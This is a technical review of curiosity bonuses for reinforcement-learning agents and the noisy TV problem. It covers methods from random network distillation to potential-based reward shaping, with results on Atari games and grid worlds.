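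The runs that reached the goal despite the TV have two possible explanations. The bonus's weight may have been low enough that going to the goal was still the best policy, and the TV only slowed the agents' learning. Or the bonus may have made watching the TV the best policy for the combined reward, and those agents happened to settle on a different one. The published result fits both explanations.

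### Four sources of prediction error

A curious agent does not need real randomness to get stuck, as the firing at walls shows. Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, published that October, list four reasons why a prediction error may be high:

- The model has seen few similar examples.
- The outcome is random.
- The model lacks some of the information it needs, or is too simple to represent the right answer.
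- The training process fails to find the best predictions that the model could make.

Prediction error is a good reason to explore only when it comes from a lack of experience, because more experience will then reduce it. This kind of error corresponds to epistemic uncertainty, while error caused by randomness, as with the TV, corresponds to aleatoric uncertainty. A better model could have predicted the wall marks. Missing information can also keep the error high. If the maze contained a clock behind a closed door that changed the lighting every few minutes, the changes would follow a strict schedule but would still surprise an agent that couldn't see the clock.

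The bonus combines all four sources in one number. Burda and colleagues proposed random network distillation, which replaces the forward model's task with one that the model can learn and whose answer is never random.

To test it, they also trained agents with the ordinary prediction-error bonus on difficult Atari games, and this time the noisy TV problem appeared in a game to which nobody had added a TV. In Montezuma's Revenge, a platform game, the player explores a temple with many rooms. The game is largely predictable, and OpenAI had expected curiosity to lead the agent through the rooms. But the researchers used *sticky actions*, a common practice in which the controls sometimes repeat the agent's last action instead of carrying out the new one. This prevents the agent from succeeding by memorizing a fixed sequence of moves.

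Sticky actions make little difference in the middle of a room, where one extra step barely changes the picture. At the boundary between two rooms, one step replaces the whole picture, and the agent cannot predict whether that step will happen. By the end of training, the agent with the prediction-error bonus was going back and forth between two rooms. It averaged 400 points, compared with 2,497 for an agent with no curiosity bonus and 8,152 for one with random network distillation.

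Burda and colleagues saw similar behavior in two other games, Pitfall! and Private Eye. In Private Eye, the prediction-error agent averaged 33 points, compared with 105 for the agent with no bonus. Three of the researchers had also worked on the August study, which found no such effect in games.

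## Curiosity rewards designed to ignore noise, 2018 to 2026

The agents that stopped at the television earned a bonus for every prediction error, including errors that more experience could not reduce. Researchers have since tried to reward only the errors that experience can reduce. Mavor-Parker, Young and colleagues (2021), in *Escaping Stochastic Traps with Aleatoric Mapping Agents*, start from a standard formula that divides a model's expected squared error into three parts:

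error = noise + bias² + variance

Noise is the randomness of the outcome. Bias is error that remains however much data the model sees, often because the model is too simple. Variance is the part of the error that depends on which data the model saw, and it shrinks with more data. A forecaster who estimates a fair coin's chance of heads from n tosses has noise of 0.25, variance of 0.25/n and no bias. One who always answers 60% has no variance but has a squared bias of 0.01, regardless of the number of tosses.

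A curious agent should go where the variance of its model's predictions is high, but it observes only the total error. The methods of the following years differ mainly in how they separate the variance from the rest of the error.

### Random network distillation

Burda and colleagues removed the noise by changing the prediction task. With their method from October 2018, random network distillation (RND), the agent no longer predicts what will happen next. It has two neural networks, and both receive only the current image, x. The target network has random settings that never change, and it turns the image into a list of numbers, f(x). The predictor network learns to produce the same list, and the bonus is its squared error:

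F = ‖f̂(x) − f(x)‖²

The target's numbers are arbitrary, but it always gives the same ones for the same image, so the task contains no noise. The designer can also avoid bias by making the predictor capable of copying the target exactly. Most of the remaining error is variance, so the predictor does well on images like those it has trained on and badly on others.

Burda and colleagues checked this with handwritten digits. They trained a predictor mostly on zeros, with a varying number of examples of another digit, and its error on new images of that digit fell as the number of examples rose. Ordinary training did not generalize well enough for the predictor to copy the target perfectly. This answered the objection that a perfect copy would make no errors on any image, new or old, and so eliminate the bonus everywhere.

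They also let the curiosity return continue past the end of each game. Otherwise an agent that died attempting a risky jump toward an unexplored room would lose all its future bonuses, and it might learn to play too safely. The task return still stopped at the end of each game, because otherwise the agent could have gained by collecting a reward near the start, dying on purpose and collecting it again.

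The main test was Montezuma's Revenge. Earlier methods that used neither human demonstrations nor the game's internal state had found about half of the 24 rooms on the first level. The best RND agent often found 22 and occasionally finished the level. RND was also the first method without those aids to beat the average human score. In runs with no task reward, one agent found 21 rooms.

This success did not carry over to Atari games in general. In *On Bonus-Based Exploration Methods in the Arcade Learning Environment*, Taïga, Fedus and colleagues (2020) added several popular bonuses, including RND, to the same learning algorithm and compared the results with ε-greedy exploration, in which the agent occasionally makes a random move. The bonuses raised the score in Montezuma's Revenge but brought no meaningful gain across the other hard-to-explore games. The bonuses that did best in Montezuma's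 Revenge often did worse than ε-greedy in easy-to-explore games. Taïga and colleagues suspected that much of the recent progress on Montezuma's Revenge came from changes to the agents' networks rather than better exploration.

RND also has its own version of the noisy TV problem. The target's output for each image is fixed, but a screen of static keeps producing images that the predictor has not been trained on. *Demystifying the Mechanisms Behind Emergent Exploration in Goal-conditioned RL* (Bastankhah, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested a mild case in a maze of four rooms, with the start and the goal in opposite corners. The agent's observations included an extra number that was zero except in one room away from the goal, where it changed to a random value between 0 and 11 at every step.

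The RND agent spent roughly 2 to 4 times as much of each episode in that room as a goal-directed agent, which received no bonus and headed for places its network represented as similar to the goal. The RND agent kept going there even after it had found the goal. The noise had only a small effect on its final success rate, which fell by about 11% from 90%, while the goal-directed agent's fell by about 8% from 98%. The two agents used quite different learning algorithms, so the noise may not explain the whole difference in the time they spent in the room.

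### Counts and memories for images

A bonus for rarely visited states has the same weakness once the states are images. Exact counts are useless because almost every image is new, so in 2016 Bellemare and colleagues replaced them with *pseudo-counts*. A model estimates the probability ρ of the current image, trains on that image once, and then gives it a new probability ρ′. The pseudo-count is

N̂ = ρ(1 − ρ′)/(ρ′ − ρ)

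and the bonus is 1/√N̂ or something similar. If one more look raises the probability from 0.010 to 0.020, the model was nearly ignorant of the image, and the pseudo-count is about 1. If the probability rises only to 0.011, the count is about 10. As Burda and colleagues explain, an image can have a positive count before the agent has ever seen it, provided that it resembles earlier ones. That solves the problem of a familiar room that looks slightly different each time. Whether it also covers random images depends on whether the model treats them as alike.

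Other bonuses, including one that Savinov and colleagues tested in 2018, use an *episodic memory* of what the agent has seen since the episode began. In a common version, the agent earns more the further its current view is from the nearest view in memory. This discourages it from walking in circles, even through places that it has never learned to predict. But a random image may be far from everything in memory, and so earn one of the highest bonuses available. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* argues that such methods escape noise only once their memory is sufficiently varied.

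### Subtracting the noise

An agent can instead keep the original task of predicting what happens next and learn how much noise to expect. Mavor-Parker, Young and colleagues (2022), in *How to Stay Curious while avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation*, call such agents aleatoric mapping agents. Their network makes two predictions about each number in the next observation, its average μ̂ and its variance σ̂². The bonus is the squared error minus the predicted variance, summed over all the numbers:

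F = Σ [(s′ − μ̂)² − ησ̂²]

The setting η determines how much of the variance to subtract. Nobody tells the network what the true variance is. It learns by minimizing

(s′ − μ̂)²/σ̂² + λ log σ̂²

A large predicted variance reduces the first term and increases the second, so it lowers their sum only where the errors are large. If the squared error averages e², the sum is smallest when σ̂² = e²/λ. With λ = 1, a network fully trained on fair coin tosses predicts a variance of 0.25. With η = 1, the average bonus for another toss is then 0.25 − 0.25 = 0.

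A weakness of the method is that the same calculation applies whatever the cause of the error. If the network makes errors on a predictable event it has seen only a few times, the predicted variance can rise to match those errors too, and the bonus for learning about the event shrinks. Mavor-Parker and colleagues acknowledge that their method may not subtract exactly the random part of the error. They add that variance estimates are less reliable in unfamiliar situations, which a curious agent seeks out.

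Tests of the method used small grid worlds of four or six rooms, where an otherwise useless action filled about half of the next observation with random values. An agent rewarded for its whole prediction error explored well without this "TV" but very little with it. RND also did badly, while the TV hardly affected the agent that subtracted the noise.

That success depended on λ. In one check with λ = 0.1, the agent found 100 new states without the TV and 92 with it. With λ = 1, it found 85 without the TV and only 5 with it. Mavor-Parker and colleagues explain that observations in these grids contain little information, which led the network to predict too little variance. A λ of 0.1 worked by deliberately overestimating the noise, in theory raising the predicted variance to ten times the true variance. The researchers replaced any negative bonus with zero.

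In Super Mario Bros. and Space Invaders, the TV was an extra action that replaced the next frame with random photographs. The noise-subtracting agent explored almost as well with the TV as without it, while agents using RND or the action-guessing features from 2017 were drawn to the TV. When there was no TV, those two methods outperformed the noise-subtracting agent, which predicted raw pixels.

Mavor-Parker and colleagues also found a noisy TV that was already part of an Atari game. In Bank Heist, the player drives through mazes robbing banks, which move to random places whenever the car enters a new maze. An agent with the 2017 bonus kept driving in and out of mazes while dropping dynamite, because it could predict neither the banks' new positions nor the explosions. Adding noise subtraction to the same features stopped this behavior. A version that predicted pixels learned that the police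 do not chase a driver who never robs a bank, so it could explore without being chased. It explored the maze well in four of five runs and stopped exploring in the fifth.

### Disagreement and hindsight

Variance can also be measured directly, by training several models and comparing them. Pathak and two colleagues proposed this in 2019. If f₁ to f_M are the predictions of M models for the same state and action, the bonus is the spread of those predictions:

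F = Var(f₁, …, f_M)

Suppose each model estimates a fair coin's chance of heads from its own n tosses. The estimates have a variance of 0.25/n, so they converge on 0.5 as n grows, and the bonus fades although the coin remains unpredictable. The method can also miss bias, since models that are too simple in the same way tend to give the same wrong answer. An agent firing at a wall would get no bonus for the marks if all its models predicted the same blur.

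Rewarding disagreement among models works only when the models have converged. In the small grid worlds, it withstood the noisy TV about as well as noise subtraction did. It failed in Mario and Space Invaders, and in Mario it did considerably worse with random pixels than with random photographs. Mavor-Parker and colleagues suggest that the spread of a few models' predictions stops being a good measure of ignorance when the TV shows a great many new images. All the models should eventually predict the same average picture, but they may need more samples than the agent collects before training ends. Training several models also takes more computation than training one.

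To separate noise from novelty, Jarrett, Tallec and colleagues (2023), in *Curiosity in Hindsight*, add a network that extracts from the outcome of each step whatever the agent could not have foreseen, such as which channel the TV switched to. The predictor receives this as an extra input and predicts the rest, so its remaining error comes from the predictable part of the world. If the added network passed on the entire outcome, the predictor would never make a mistake and the agent would never get a bonus. To prevent this, the method penalizes any extracted information that depends on the state and action. On Atari games with sticky actions, which had sent an earlier agent back and forth between two rooms, it did better than the same curiosity method without hindsight.

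### Learning progress with a second network

In 1991, Schmidhuber proposed rewarding an agent when its model's prediction error falls, but measuring this properly required re-testing the model on the agent's whole history. Two recent methods avoid the re-testing by using a second network.

Learning Progress Monitoring (LPM), the method that *Beyond Noisy-TVs* introduced in 2025, updates its model of the world at regular intervals. The second network learns how large the errors of the previous version were in each kind of situation. The bonus is

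F = ĝ − log e

where e is the current model's squared error on the latest observation, and ĝ is the second network's estimate of log e for the previous version. Designers could also save the old model and run it on the new observation. But one comparison depends heavily on luck, and it can come out negative even when the model has learned something. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* proves, under simplifying assumptions about the noise, that using the expected old error solves this. The bonus is then at least proportional to the information gained, and it is zero only when the model has learned nothing.

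Because of the logarithm, halving an error of 0.5 earns the same bonus as halving an error of 0.001, about 0.69. In the earlier example, the error in predicting the flashing light halved with every observation, so the bonus would not fade. A real network eventually stops improving, but until then the agent can earn as much from refining a good prediction as from correcting a bad one.

One test used pairs of handwritten digits. A zero was always followed by the same zero, while a one was followed by a random digit from 2 to 9. LPM's bonus for both kinds of pair fell to zero after about 150 training steps. The bonus with noise subtraction took about 400 steps, and until then it differed between the two kinds. A bonus based on episodic memory stayed higher for the random pairs.

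The other results from the test with the car in a valley show how much the ranking depends on the noise. The table gives the share of possible combinations of position and speed each agent explored, with and without the control that froze the car and produced random observations.

| Bonus | Without the control | With the control |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Disagreement | 91.2% | 61.0% |
| Episodic memory | 82.2% | 53.5% |
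| LPM | 76.5% | 67.0% |
| RND | 45.5% | 28.0% |
| Noise subtraction | 33.0% | 13.2% |

Noise hurt LPM the least, but without noise it explored less than disagreement or episodic memory. With noise, its lead over disagreement was smaller than the variation between its own runs, and there were only five runs. Episodic memory was also narrowly ahead in a 3D maze until the researchers added noise. In Montezuma's Revenge, LPM scored its first points within 20 million steps, while RND needed at least twice as many.

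Curiosity-Critic, which Bhaskara and Wang introduced in April 2026, starts from a reward that took too much computation for Schmidhuber to use: the improvement in the model's predictions of everything the agent has seen so far. Without discounting, the sum of this reward over all of training telescopes, like the sum of potential-based shaping rewards. Suppose the agent visits a cell at step 100. The model's error on that visit may change at every later step, but the intermediate values cancel, so the visit contributes its error at step 100 minus its error at the end of training.

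The agent cannot know the final error in advance, so a second network, the critic, estimates it:

F = e − ĉ

Here e is the model's present error and ĉ is the critic's estimate of the error that will remain. The critic learns from the model's error just after each update. Its task is easier than the model's because it only has to learn a single number, how hard an observation is to predict. The estimate also includes any bias that training can't remove, so if the model were too simple to predict the marks on a wall, the agent would eventually stop receiving a bonus for them.

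If the critic's estimate for a noisy place is too low, the bonus there stays high, so the agent returns, and each visit gives the critic more data to correct the estimate. An estimate that is too high for a learnable place is harder to correct, because the agent has little reason to go back.

Bhaskara and Wang tested the idea on a 30-by-30 grid. Each cell in one half showed its own fixed pattern of 200 black or white pixels, and each cell in the other half showed a new random pattern on every visit. The table gives the model's average error on the fixed patterns after 35,000 steps.

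| Bonus | Final error |
| --- | --- |
| Curiosity-Critic | 1.86 |
| RND, given the agent's position | 2.22 |
| No bonus, random moves | 2.35 |
| Progress after one update | 2.94 |
| Visit counts | 5.59 |
| RND, given the pixels | 6.84 |
| Prediction error | 7.11 |

The two RND results show that the method is vulnerable to noise in its networks' inputs. RND works as a rough visit count when the networks receive the agent's position, because the random patterns never reach them. When they receive the pixels instead, the noisy half of the grid always looks new, and the agent does nearly as badly as one rewarded for prediction error. A designer who knew which inputs were noisy could leave them out, but the noisy TV is mainly a problem when the designer doesn't know this.

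An agent moving at random also did better than one given a simple version of the 1991 reward, based on its progress after a single update. Progress after one update is a noisy measure of what the model can still learn. The critic averages over many of these measurements, and within 400 steps its estimate for the random cells was within 5% of the true value. In the last 5,000 steps, the Curiosity-Critic agent spent 71% of its time in the learnable half of the grid, compared with 43% for the agent that moved at random. But the grid has no walls or obstacles, which makes random movement unusually effective, and Bhaskara and Wang have not tested the method on anything larger.

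### Information gain over a whole plan

These bonuses treat each step separately, except for episodic memory, which discourages repetition but ignores what the agent learned in earlier episodes. An agent planning a route through a maze could plan repeated visits to one uncertain junction and count the full bonus for each, even though it would learn most of what it can from the first. *CIG* (Joseph, Fechner and colleagues, May 2026) corrects for this with a reward called conditional information gain.

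Their agent learns a model of the world and practices on imagined sequences of about 15 steps. For each step, the bonus is

F = log(D + σ² − E)

D is the disagreement among five models about that step, and σ² is an allowance for noise, which the researchers estimate from the models' past errors. E is the part of the disagreement that earlier steps in the same plan already account for. To calculate E, the method checks whether the models differ in the same pattern at the earlier step and the later one. If they do, observing the earlier step would largely show which model is right about the later one.

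For a plan of two steps, E = k²/(D₁ + σ²), where D₁ is the disagreement at the first step and k measures the overlap between the two patterns. Let the disagreement be 1 at both steps, with σ² = 0.1. If the steps involve unrelated unknowns, k is 0 and the second step earns log 1.1, or about 0.10. If they involve the same unknown, k is 1 and the second step earns log 0.19, or about −1.66. A step on which the models already agree earns log 0.1, or about −2.30, so a second look at the same junction earns only slightly more than a look at something familiar.

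Calculating the exact information gain would require considering every possible setting of a neural network, so Joseph and colleagues use the five models instead. But one informative observation could be enough to tell five models apart, leaving nothing to reward for the rest of the plan. They avoid this problem by summarizing the overlap between each pair of steps as a single number. A 15-step plan then needs only a 15-by-15 table, which takes little time to compute compared with running the models. Without this simplification, exploration stalled early in training in a test with a four-legged robot in a maze.

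They compared the method with six others on twelve tasks, five of which included a TV that the agent could trigger. On the three grid-world tasks with a TV, RND, the 2017 curiosity bonus and the methods based on episodic memory almost never succeeded. Only conditional information gain and ordinary disagreement still solved the tasks, and conditional information gain solved more of them. Joseph and colleagues write that these two methods are immune to such noise by construction. Disagreement's failures in Mario and Space Invaders suggest that this claim is too strong, and that the immunity holds only where five models can learn to agree about the noise. In these tests, both methods also used a compressed description of each observation instead of its raw pixels, which may have made agreement easier.

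Without a TV, the advantage of conditional information gain was less consistent. In one maze full of obstacles, a bonus for varied observations succeeded about twice as often, but that bonus failed when the researchers added the TV. On a button puzzle with a TV, a combination of disagreement and episodic memory performed better than conditional information gain, and Joseph and colleagues say they cannot explain why. The method has been tried only with short imagined plans. The time it needs grows with the cube of the plan's length, so it may be impractical for agents that learn from episodes of hundreds of steps.

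### Which rewards favor informative actions

An agent may do badly in such tests because its reward is wrong or because the agent has not learned to pursue it well. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett, October 2026) isolates the first cause by working out mathematically what a perfect agent would do under each reward.

The main example is a machine whose alarm may ring once, at a time the agent cannot predict, or never. At the start, the agent makes a permanent choice. It can inspect the machine, which reveals whether the alarm will ever ring but switches off a display. Or it can play with the display, which shows partly random digits and colors when the agent presses its buttons. The agent already knows the rule behind the display, so it has nothing to learn from it. Either way, the agent can hear the alarm if it rings.

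Inspecting is clearly more informative, because an agent that inspects knows the rule and can reproduce everything the display would have shown. If it plays instead, it cannot recover the answer that inspecting would have given, since however long the alarm has been silent, it could still ring later.

A perfect agent rewarded for surprise plays with the display. Either choice gives it 2 bits of surprise at the first observation, but the display then gives it another bit every other step forever. An agent with a pseudo-count bonus also skips the inspection if it plans at least 64 steps ahead, because the working display shows it a greater variety of observations. An agent rewarded for *empowerment*, which measures how much its actions can influence what it observes later, skips the inspection too, because the buttons affect the display but not the alarm.

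An agent rewarded for information gain inspects the machine if it discounts later rewards. If the alarm is as likely to ring at some point as never to ring, and each later step is half as likely a time for it to ring as the one before, the agent starts with 2 bits of uncertainty. Inspecting removes 1 bit immediately and leaves 1 bit, on average, to be resolved by waiting, while an agent that plays has to wait for both. Inspecting is better only because 1 bit arrives sooner, so without discounting the two choices are worth the same.

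Small changes in the reward formula can also matter. Suppose an agent can either learn four unknown bits at once or learn three of them one at a time and never learn the fourth. Information gain is 4 bits for the first option and 3 for the second. If the reward is instead the sum of the absolute changes in the agent's beliefs about the 16 possibilities, learning everything at once earns 1.875, while each separate bit earns 1, for a total of 3. The agent then prefers the option that teaches it less, because learning in steps produces more total change in its beliefs.

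Viteri and colleagues also prove that if there are finitely many possible worlds and the agent gives each some chance of being the real one, a strictly more informative policy always has a higher total information gain without discounting. The theorem doesn't cover the alarm, which could ring after any of infinitely many delays. They construct another score that works even in that case, but no program can compute it in general.

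These results apply to rewards that the agent computes exactly and maximizes perfectly. They explain why rewards for surprise and novelty would attract even an agent with unlimited computing power to a random display. But they do not show that LPM or conditional information gain would prevent this, because both are approximations and could fail in ways the exact quantity does not.

### Whether people watch the noisy TV

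*Beyond Noisy-TVs* presents LPM as an imitation of people, citing a 2021 study in which Ten and colleagues found that people track their own learning progress as they explore. If learning progress alone drove their exploration, people would soon lose interest in random events.

Modirshanechi, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *The Curse of Optimism*, had participants search for rewards in an environment with a highly random region that contained none. Participants kept returning to that region, and those with more reason to hope for a better reward somewhere were more persistent. Their choices matched those of a simulated agent that seeks novelty, not one that seeks information gain. The researchers' explanation is that people put up with the distraction because novelty takes much less computation to track than information gain.

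## Bonuses built to leave the best policy unchanged, 2012 to 2025

A bonus that ignores noise can still distract an agent from its task. In a maze with many unvisited rooms, a curious agent may keep exploring when it should go to the exit. Potential-based shaping avoids this problem by leaving the best policy unchanged, but the 1999 theorem covers only rewards built from a fixed number for each state. A state's novelty isn't fixed, because it depends on where the agent has already been. Between 2012 and 2025, researchers looked for a similar guarantee for bonuses that depend on the agent's history.

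### Potentials that change during training

Devlin and Kudenko (2012), in *Dynamic Potential-Based Reward Shaping*, allowed the potential of a state to change while the agent learns:

F = γΦ(s′, t′) − Φ(s, t)

Here t is the time when the agent arrived in state s, and t′ is the time when it arrived in s′. If a state's potential is 5 when the agent enters and 8 when it leaves, the bonus for leaving subtracts 5. Each potential therefore still appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, and the sum telescopes as before.

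Laud had argued that an agent cannot settle on a policy until its shaping reward stops changing. Devlin and Kudenko tested this in a maze where the shortest route took 41 steps. Each time the agent entered a cell, they gave the cell a new random potential between 0 and 50. In another version, cells further from the goal tended to get higher potentials, which encouraged the agent to move away from the goal. The agents learned the 41-step route in both versions, although they took longer than an agent with no shaping.

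This result allows novelty to serve as a potential, which is different from adding a bonus for novelty directly. With γ = 0.9, an agent that enters a cell with a novelty of 1 would receive 0.9 and then lose 1 on its next move, whereas an ordinary curiosity bonus is not subtracted later.

### Taking the bonus back

Forbes, Gupta and colleagues (2024), in *Potential-Based Reward Shaping For Intrinsic Motivation*, found a way to convert almost any existing bonus. The agent receives the bonus as usual until the last move of the episode, and then loses everything it has accumulated. In an episode of N moves with bonuses F₀, F₁ and so on, the reward for the last move includes

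−[F₀/γᴺ⁻¹ + F₁/γᴺ⁻² + … + F_(N−2)/γ]

The divisions make up for discounting. With γ = 0.9, a bonus of 1 on the first of ten moves requires a deduction of 2.58 on the last, because a reward nine moves later is worth only 0.387 times as much.

Halfway through an episode, an agent can't raise its return by collecting more bonuses, because a deduction at the end will cancel them. The agent will also lose the bonuses it has already earned, but its remaining actions can't change the discounted value of that loss. Ending the episode earlier or later changes only the size of the deduction needed to produce that value. The agent's remaining choices therefore affect only the task return. The proof requires that no bonus depend on actions the agent takes later, which excludes most rewards for empowerment.

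A perfect agent would ignore such a bonus from the start. The method helps only because real agents are slow to connect a bonus with a deduction hundreds of moves later. Forbes and colleagues delayed the deduction so that the bonus could guide the agent early in training.

The delay can also discourage exploration. Exploration bonuses are usually positive, so the deduction at the end of an episode is large, and the agent may learn to avoid the places where its episodes end. Those are often the distant places it needs to explore. A second version reduces this problem by subtracting the average bonus from each bonus, which makes the expected deduction zero.

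The researchers tested both versions in a small grid world where the agent had to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. The bonus was α/n, where n was the number of times the agent had visited the same situation within the episode. The table compares their mildest setting with the one where the bonus most often changed the best policy.

| Reward | α = 0.005, γ = 0.99: training steps | Moves to goal | α = 0.025, γ = 0.995: training steps | Moves to goal |
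| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No bonus | 2.95 million | 35.9 | did not learn | – |
| Ordinary bonus | 1.46 million | 37.3 | 6.07 million | 62.0 |
| Bonus taken back | 2.29 million | 37.1 | did not learn | – |
| Taken back, average subtracted | 1.67 million | 36.4 | 1.26 million | 51.2 |

With the larger bonus, agents trained on the second version learned almost five times as fast as those trained on the ordinary bonus and found a shorter route. With the smaller bonus, they learned slightly more slowly. Forbes and colleagues suggest that in easy environments the agent can discover that the bonus is worthless before it has solved the task.

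Later that year, *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (Forbes, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues, 2024) generalized the method so that each bonus can be subtracted from the agent's reward at any later point in the episode, as long as the full amount is subtracted. The paper proved that every potential-based shaping reward can be written in this form.

### Why repayment failed in Montezuma's Revenge

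The grid world's episodes lasted at most 640 moves. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025), by some of the same researchers, reports results from Montezuma's Revenge, where an episode could last 4,500. The bonus was random network distillation, and the discount factor was 0.99. In the longest episodes, a bonus from the start had to be divided by 0.99⁴⁵⁰⁰, so the final deduction could reach about 10¹⁹. After deductions of this size, the agent stood still with a probability of almost 1 and never scored a point. The researchers ran each version of the method only once, but the size of the deductions leaves little doubt that they caused the failure.

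Taking back each bonus after one move avoided the explosion and worked better than any longer delay tested. But it left the bonus little time to influence the agent, which still scored significantly less than an agent with the ordinary bonus.

They also tried a 2022 method by Behboudian and colleagues that fades the bonus to zero during training. The agent did well at first, but its score fell rapidly as the bonus approached zero, halfway through training, and never recovered. Fading guarantees that only the task reward matters in the end, but an agent that still needs the bonus to find that reward may stop finding it.

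### Correcting only the bonuses that change a decision

All potential-based methods make the total bonus independent of the agent's choices, which is stricter than necessary. For example, a bonus that always equals the task reward doubles every return and leaves the best policy unchanged, but canceling it would remove useful feedback. The 2025 paper's method, action-dependent optimality-preserving shaping (ADOPS), leaves such a bonus alone because it corrects bonuses only when they would change which action is best.

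The agent keeps separate estimates of future task reward and future bonuses. If an action is worse than the current policy's average in task reward alone, the method lowers the bonus until the action is also worse in total. Otherwise, the method raises the bonus, where necessary, until the action is at least as good as the average in total.

Suppose a state is worth 1 in task reward and 2 in bonuses, for a total of 3. The table shows what happens to three actions.

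| Task value | Bonus value | Total | Correction to the bonus |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.8 | 2.1 | 2.9 | none |
| 0.8 | 2.5 | 3.3 | lowered by just over 0.3 |
| 1.1 | 1.7 | 2.8 | raised by 0.2 |

This does not contradict the 1999 result that every other form of shaping fails in some environment, because ADOPS adjusts the reward to the environment the agent is in. However, the proof of its guarantee assumes that the agent's estimates are accurate and that training never settles on a policy that the agent could improve by changing one action in one state.

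Estimates are poor early in training, so the researchers also tested a version that introduces the corrections gradually. Over 20 runs, it scored higher than the ordinary bonus (p = 0.038). The other two versions also averaged more than the ordinary bonus, but the paper reports no significant result for them. All three beat fading (p < 0.0001). The evidence for an advantage over the ordinary bonus is modest, since it comes from one of three versions in a single game.

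A version that started with half the usual bonus weight learned faster than the others. Some of the early success of fading the bonus may therefore have come from the weight passing through a better value on its way to zero.

### Constraining the agent instead of the bonus

Chen, Hong and colleagues (2022), in *Redeeming Intrinsic Rewards via Constrained Optimization*, left the bonus unchanged and restricted the choice of policy. The agent maximizes task reward plus bonus, but only among policies with the highest possible task return. In principle, the bonus then only affects which of those policies the agent chooses.

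Nobody knows the highest possible task return during training, so the method trains a second policy on the task reward alone and uses its return as the standard. The first policy, the curious one, learns from

R′ = (1 + α)R + F

If the curious policy earns less task reward than the task-only policy, α rises and the task reward gets more weight. If it earns more, α falls. The two policies take turns collecting experience, and each learns from what the other collected, so the task-only policy can adopt behavior that the curious one discovered.

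The researchers illustrated this in a small world with a task reward at the top and randomly placed objects along a corridor at the bottom. The objects distracted the agent with the ordinary bonus, and it did worse than an agent with no bonus. With the constraint, α fell for about the first 500,000 steps, while the agent was exploring, and rose after the agent found the task reward.

They then compared methods on 61 Atari games by the probability that one method beats another on a randomly chosen game. Against training without a bonus, random network distillation scored only 0.49 and the constrained version scored 0.65. The constrained version also scored 0.59 against a bonus that faded on a fixed schedule. In most games α rose during training, but in Carnival it fell near the end just as the score jumped, so a schedule that always reduces exploration would have been wrong there. On the games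 where the bonus had helped most, the constrained version did about as well as ordinary random network distillation.

The exact constraint fully protects the task, but the agent uses an approximation that does not. Before either policy has found the goal, both have a task return of zero, so an agent that watches a noisy TV satisfies the constraint. The method can detect that the bonus is reducing task reward only once the other policy earns some. Its results were also less consistent when it used the 2017 curiosity bonus, and Chen and colleagues could not tell whether the bonus or the method's settings were responsible.

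### Learning as a decision problem

Lidayan and colleagues started from the more basic question of how an agent should explore if it knows that it is learning. They used a *Bayes-adaptive Markov decision process*, in which a state consists of the agent's physical situation and its whole history of observations, actions and rewards. The agent begins with probabilities for the environments it might be in, and each observation moves it to a new state of knowledge. A policy in this larger problem is a complete learning algorithm because it specifies what the agent does after every possible experience.

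Their example is a caterpillar that hatches on a weed, where each meal is worth 21. A nearby bush has a 10% chance of offering meals worth 150 and otherwise offers nothing. Moving between the plants costs 5. With γ = 0.95, eating at the weed forever is worth 21/0.05 = 420. Trying the bush once, then staying if it has food and going back if it doesn't, is worth 600 on average, so the caterpillar should try the bush.

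Many standard algorithms would not try the bush, except through occasional random moves. They compare fixed plans as if they would never learn anything more. Moving to the bush and staying there whatever happens is worth 280, so the weed looks better. A bonus of 150 for the first meal at the bush would raise 280 to 422.5 and send the caterpillar to look. The bonus compensates for the algorithms' failure to count the benefit of being able to change plans later.

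The framework divides the value of physical state s and history h into two parts:

value of opportunity = V(s, h₀)

value of information = V(s, h) − V(s, h₀)

V is the return an ideal learner could expect, and h₀ is the history before it has learned anything. The *value of opportunity* is the return a newcomer could expect from the same place. The *value of information* is how much the agent's experience changes that expected return. A newcomer on the weed can expect 600. A caterpillar there that already knew what the bush offered could expect 662.5 on average, so the information is worth about 62.

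A bonus for prediction error or novelty is a proxy for the value of information, and a reward for getting closer to a goal is a proxy for the value of opportunity. A poor proxy misleads the agent, as prediction error does when the agent watches a noisy TV. A penalty for surprise can also fail. It may keep a driverless taxi away from erratic drivers, but if it also applies to changing advertisements, the taxi will make pointless detours around Times Square.

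### Potentials based on knowledge

In this larger problem, a potential can depend on everything the agent has experienced:

F = γφ(h′) − φ(h)

Lidayan and colleagues proved that such a reward never changes which learning algorithms are best, and that any reward without this form changes which are best in some problem. The proof again uses a telescoping sum, but it is harder than the 1999 proof because the rewards the agent observes are part of its history and so affect what it knows.

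This theorem is useful for *meta-learning*, which trains a program to learn well. In one test, the program had ten pulls on two slot machines, one paying 90% of the time and the other 10%, without knowing which was which. The researchers used the number of pulls on whichever machine had paid first as a potential. The program then learned sooner to stick with a winner, and still reached the best strategy. When they gave the same number directly as a reward, the program kept pulling the worse machine whenever that machine had happened to pay first.

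Ordinary training looks for a policy that does well in an episode, so the potential at the end of the episode can affect which policy it favors. If the potential φ is the latest prediction error, it is high in front of the TV, and a policy that ends the episode there finishes with a high potential. Setting the final potential to zero, or taking back the bonuses as Forbes and colleagues do, would remove this advantage. Lidayan and colleagues object that this is wrong for a reward that measures knowledge, because what an agent learned in one episode is still useful in the next.

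Their alternative carries the potential over from one episode to the next and requires that it never fall or exceed some limit. If φ starts at 0 and cannot exceed 100, it can rise by 1 or more in at most 100 episodes. After the last of these, the bonus cannot make up for a loss of 1 in task return. The same argument works for any smaller amount, so a policy that is best under the combined reward eventually gets arbitrarily close to the best policy for the task. The theorem gives no bound on how long this takes, and the bonus can still mislead the agent in the meantime.

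### Levers, a car and a rebuilt curiosity reward

The simplest test had 100 levers, one of which gave a reward of 10 at every pull. The potential was the number of different levers the agent had tried. With γ = 0.9 and k levers already tried, the bonus is 0.9(k + 1) − k for pulling a new lever and 0.9k − k for pulling an old one, so it is always 0.9 higher for a new lever. Once the agent has tried all 100, the bonus is −10 for every pull, so it no longer favors any lever. The agent tried more levers than an agent without the bonus and then settled on the one that gave the reward.

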